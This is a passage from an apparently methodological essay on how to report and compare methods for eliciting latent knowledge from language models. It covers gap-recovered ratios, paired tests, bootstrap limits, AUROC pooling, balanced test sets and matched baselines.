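A claim that reports the share of the gap recovered should also report the absolute scores of the baseline, the method and the ceiling. Readers can then see when the gap between baseline and ceiling is too small for the ratio to mean much, as it was on the task about authors' gender.

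A claim that reports an average should also report the results for each model and dataset, because one model can account for most of a gain, as T5 did for CCS. For commercial models, it should also include the test date. In *HALLMARK*, Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate on the same dataset rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook it on the main score between the two runs, although the difference was too small to matter. Both reporting rules are inferences.

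*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* calls for uncertainty estimates, but the right estimate depends on the comparison. When two methods answer the same questions, a paired test is more sensitive than an unpaired one. Li and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that exactly one of the two methods gets right. On the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, with the 4-billion-parameter model, only the probe was right on 52 questions, and only the other method was right on about 30. The difference of 22 has a standard error of about 9 (the square root of 82), so the probe leads by 2.4 standard errors. An unpaired test, which treats the two accuracies as coming from different questions, would give only 1.9. Li and colleagues also used a stricter significance threshold because they made several comparisons.

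Results also vary with the random starting point used in training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trains each design from 100 random starting points and reports both the median and the best result. The median is the better guide to what a user should expect, since choosing the best run would require labels.

The uncertainty of a score is hard to estimate when the test set has very few positive examples. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate it, draws many new samples from the test set with replacement and calculates the score on each. If the test set contains only three positives, about 5% of these samples will contain none, and AUROC is then undefined. *Intention Collapse* omits the confidence interval in such cases. Drawing the positives and negatives separately would avoid undefined scores, but three positives would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

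### Four objections

Prior correction does not change the AUROC of zero-shot answers within one dataset and one prompt. A researcher who reports only AUROC in that setting therefore does not need the corrected answers as a second baseline.

The argument fails when a paper pools datasets or prompts with different label biases. Suppose positives score 5 and negatives 3 on one dataset, while positives score 1 and negatives −1 on another of the same size. AUROC is 1 on each dataset, but it falls to 0.75 when they are pooled, because the second dataset's positives score below the first's negatives. Correcting the bias in each dataset separately brings it back to 1. Researchers should therefore calculate AUROC within each dataset and then average. A good AUROC also doesn't help someone who needs yes-no answers and has no way to set the threshold.

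A balanced test set is reasonable when the reported measures do not depend on the proportion of positives in it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* uses one so that the imbalance in its training data does not distort the evaluation. It reports AUROC and the share of positives caught at a fixed false-positive rate, both of which meet this condition. A balanced set also contains enough positives and negatives to estimate the true-positive and false-positive rates well.

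Methods that classify a whole batch together can exploit equal label shares, as Veilleux and colleagues showed, so balanced data are a fair convention only if no method in the comparison does this. Even then, the scores may not describe performance in use. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examines 30 medical image tasks and finds that a change in label shares can make a model's probabilities, decision rule and performance estimate unreliable. Its proposed remedy starts by estimating the label shares where the model will be used. Balanced results are still worth reporting, alongside results at other label shares.

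Whether it is fair to give a prompt baseline a 50/50 threshold, which assumes that half the answers are "Yes", depends on the competing method. CCS makes the same assumption when it subtracts the averages, so withholding it from the prompt would favour CCS. A probe whose threshold comes from comparisons of numbers does not use the label shares of the new task, so its matching baseline is a prompt with a threshold from the same comparisons, or one corrected with empty inputs.

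Users normally get the model's raw answer, so raw zero-shot is the right baseline for claiming that a method is more accurate than ordinary use. The stronger claim, that a model's activations contain knowledge missing from its output, needs the corrected baseline. Reporting both baselines keeps the two claims separate. On unbalanced data, the 50/50 threshold can lower the corrected baseline's accuracy instead of raising it, so a method that beats the corrected baseline but not the raw one has shown little.

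The last objection is the extra work these comparisons require, which is small for most of the list once an experiment is running. The majority label requires only counting, and a prior correction reuses the zero-shot scores. Untrained probes and principal components use activations already recorded for the main method. Shrivastava and colleagues ran prompts with up to 32 examples in a few minutes, while ICM took hours. Changing the label shares in the test set usually means resampling saved scores or activations.

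Retraining on several label shares takes little compute for a linear probe but a lot for a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning a baseline on matched labels also takes a lot of compute. Strong baselines require expertise too, as McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge for numerical methods. A team that can't run one of these comparisons can make a narrower claim. Without a matched-label baseline, it can still report that a probe trained on 2,000 labelled questions was more accurate than a prompt with no labelled examples, which may be useful. It can't conclude from this that the model has latent knowledge that the prompt failed to elicit.
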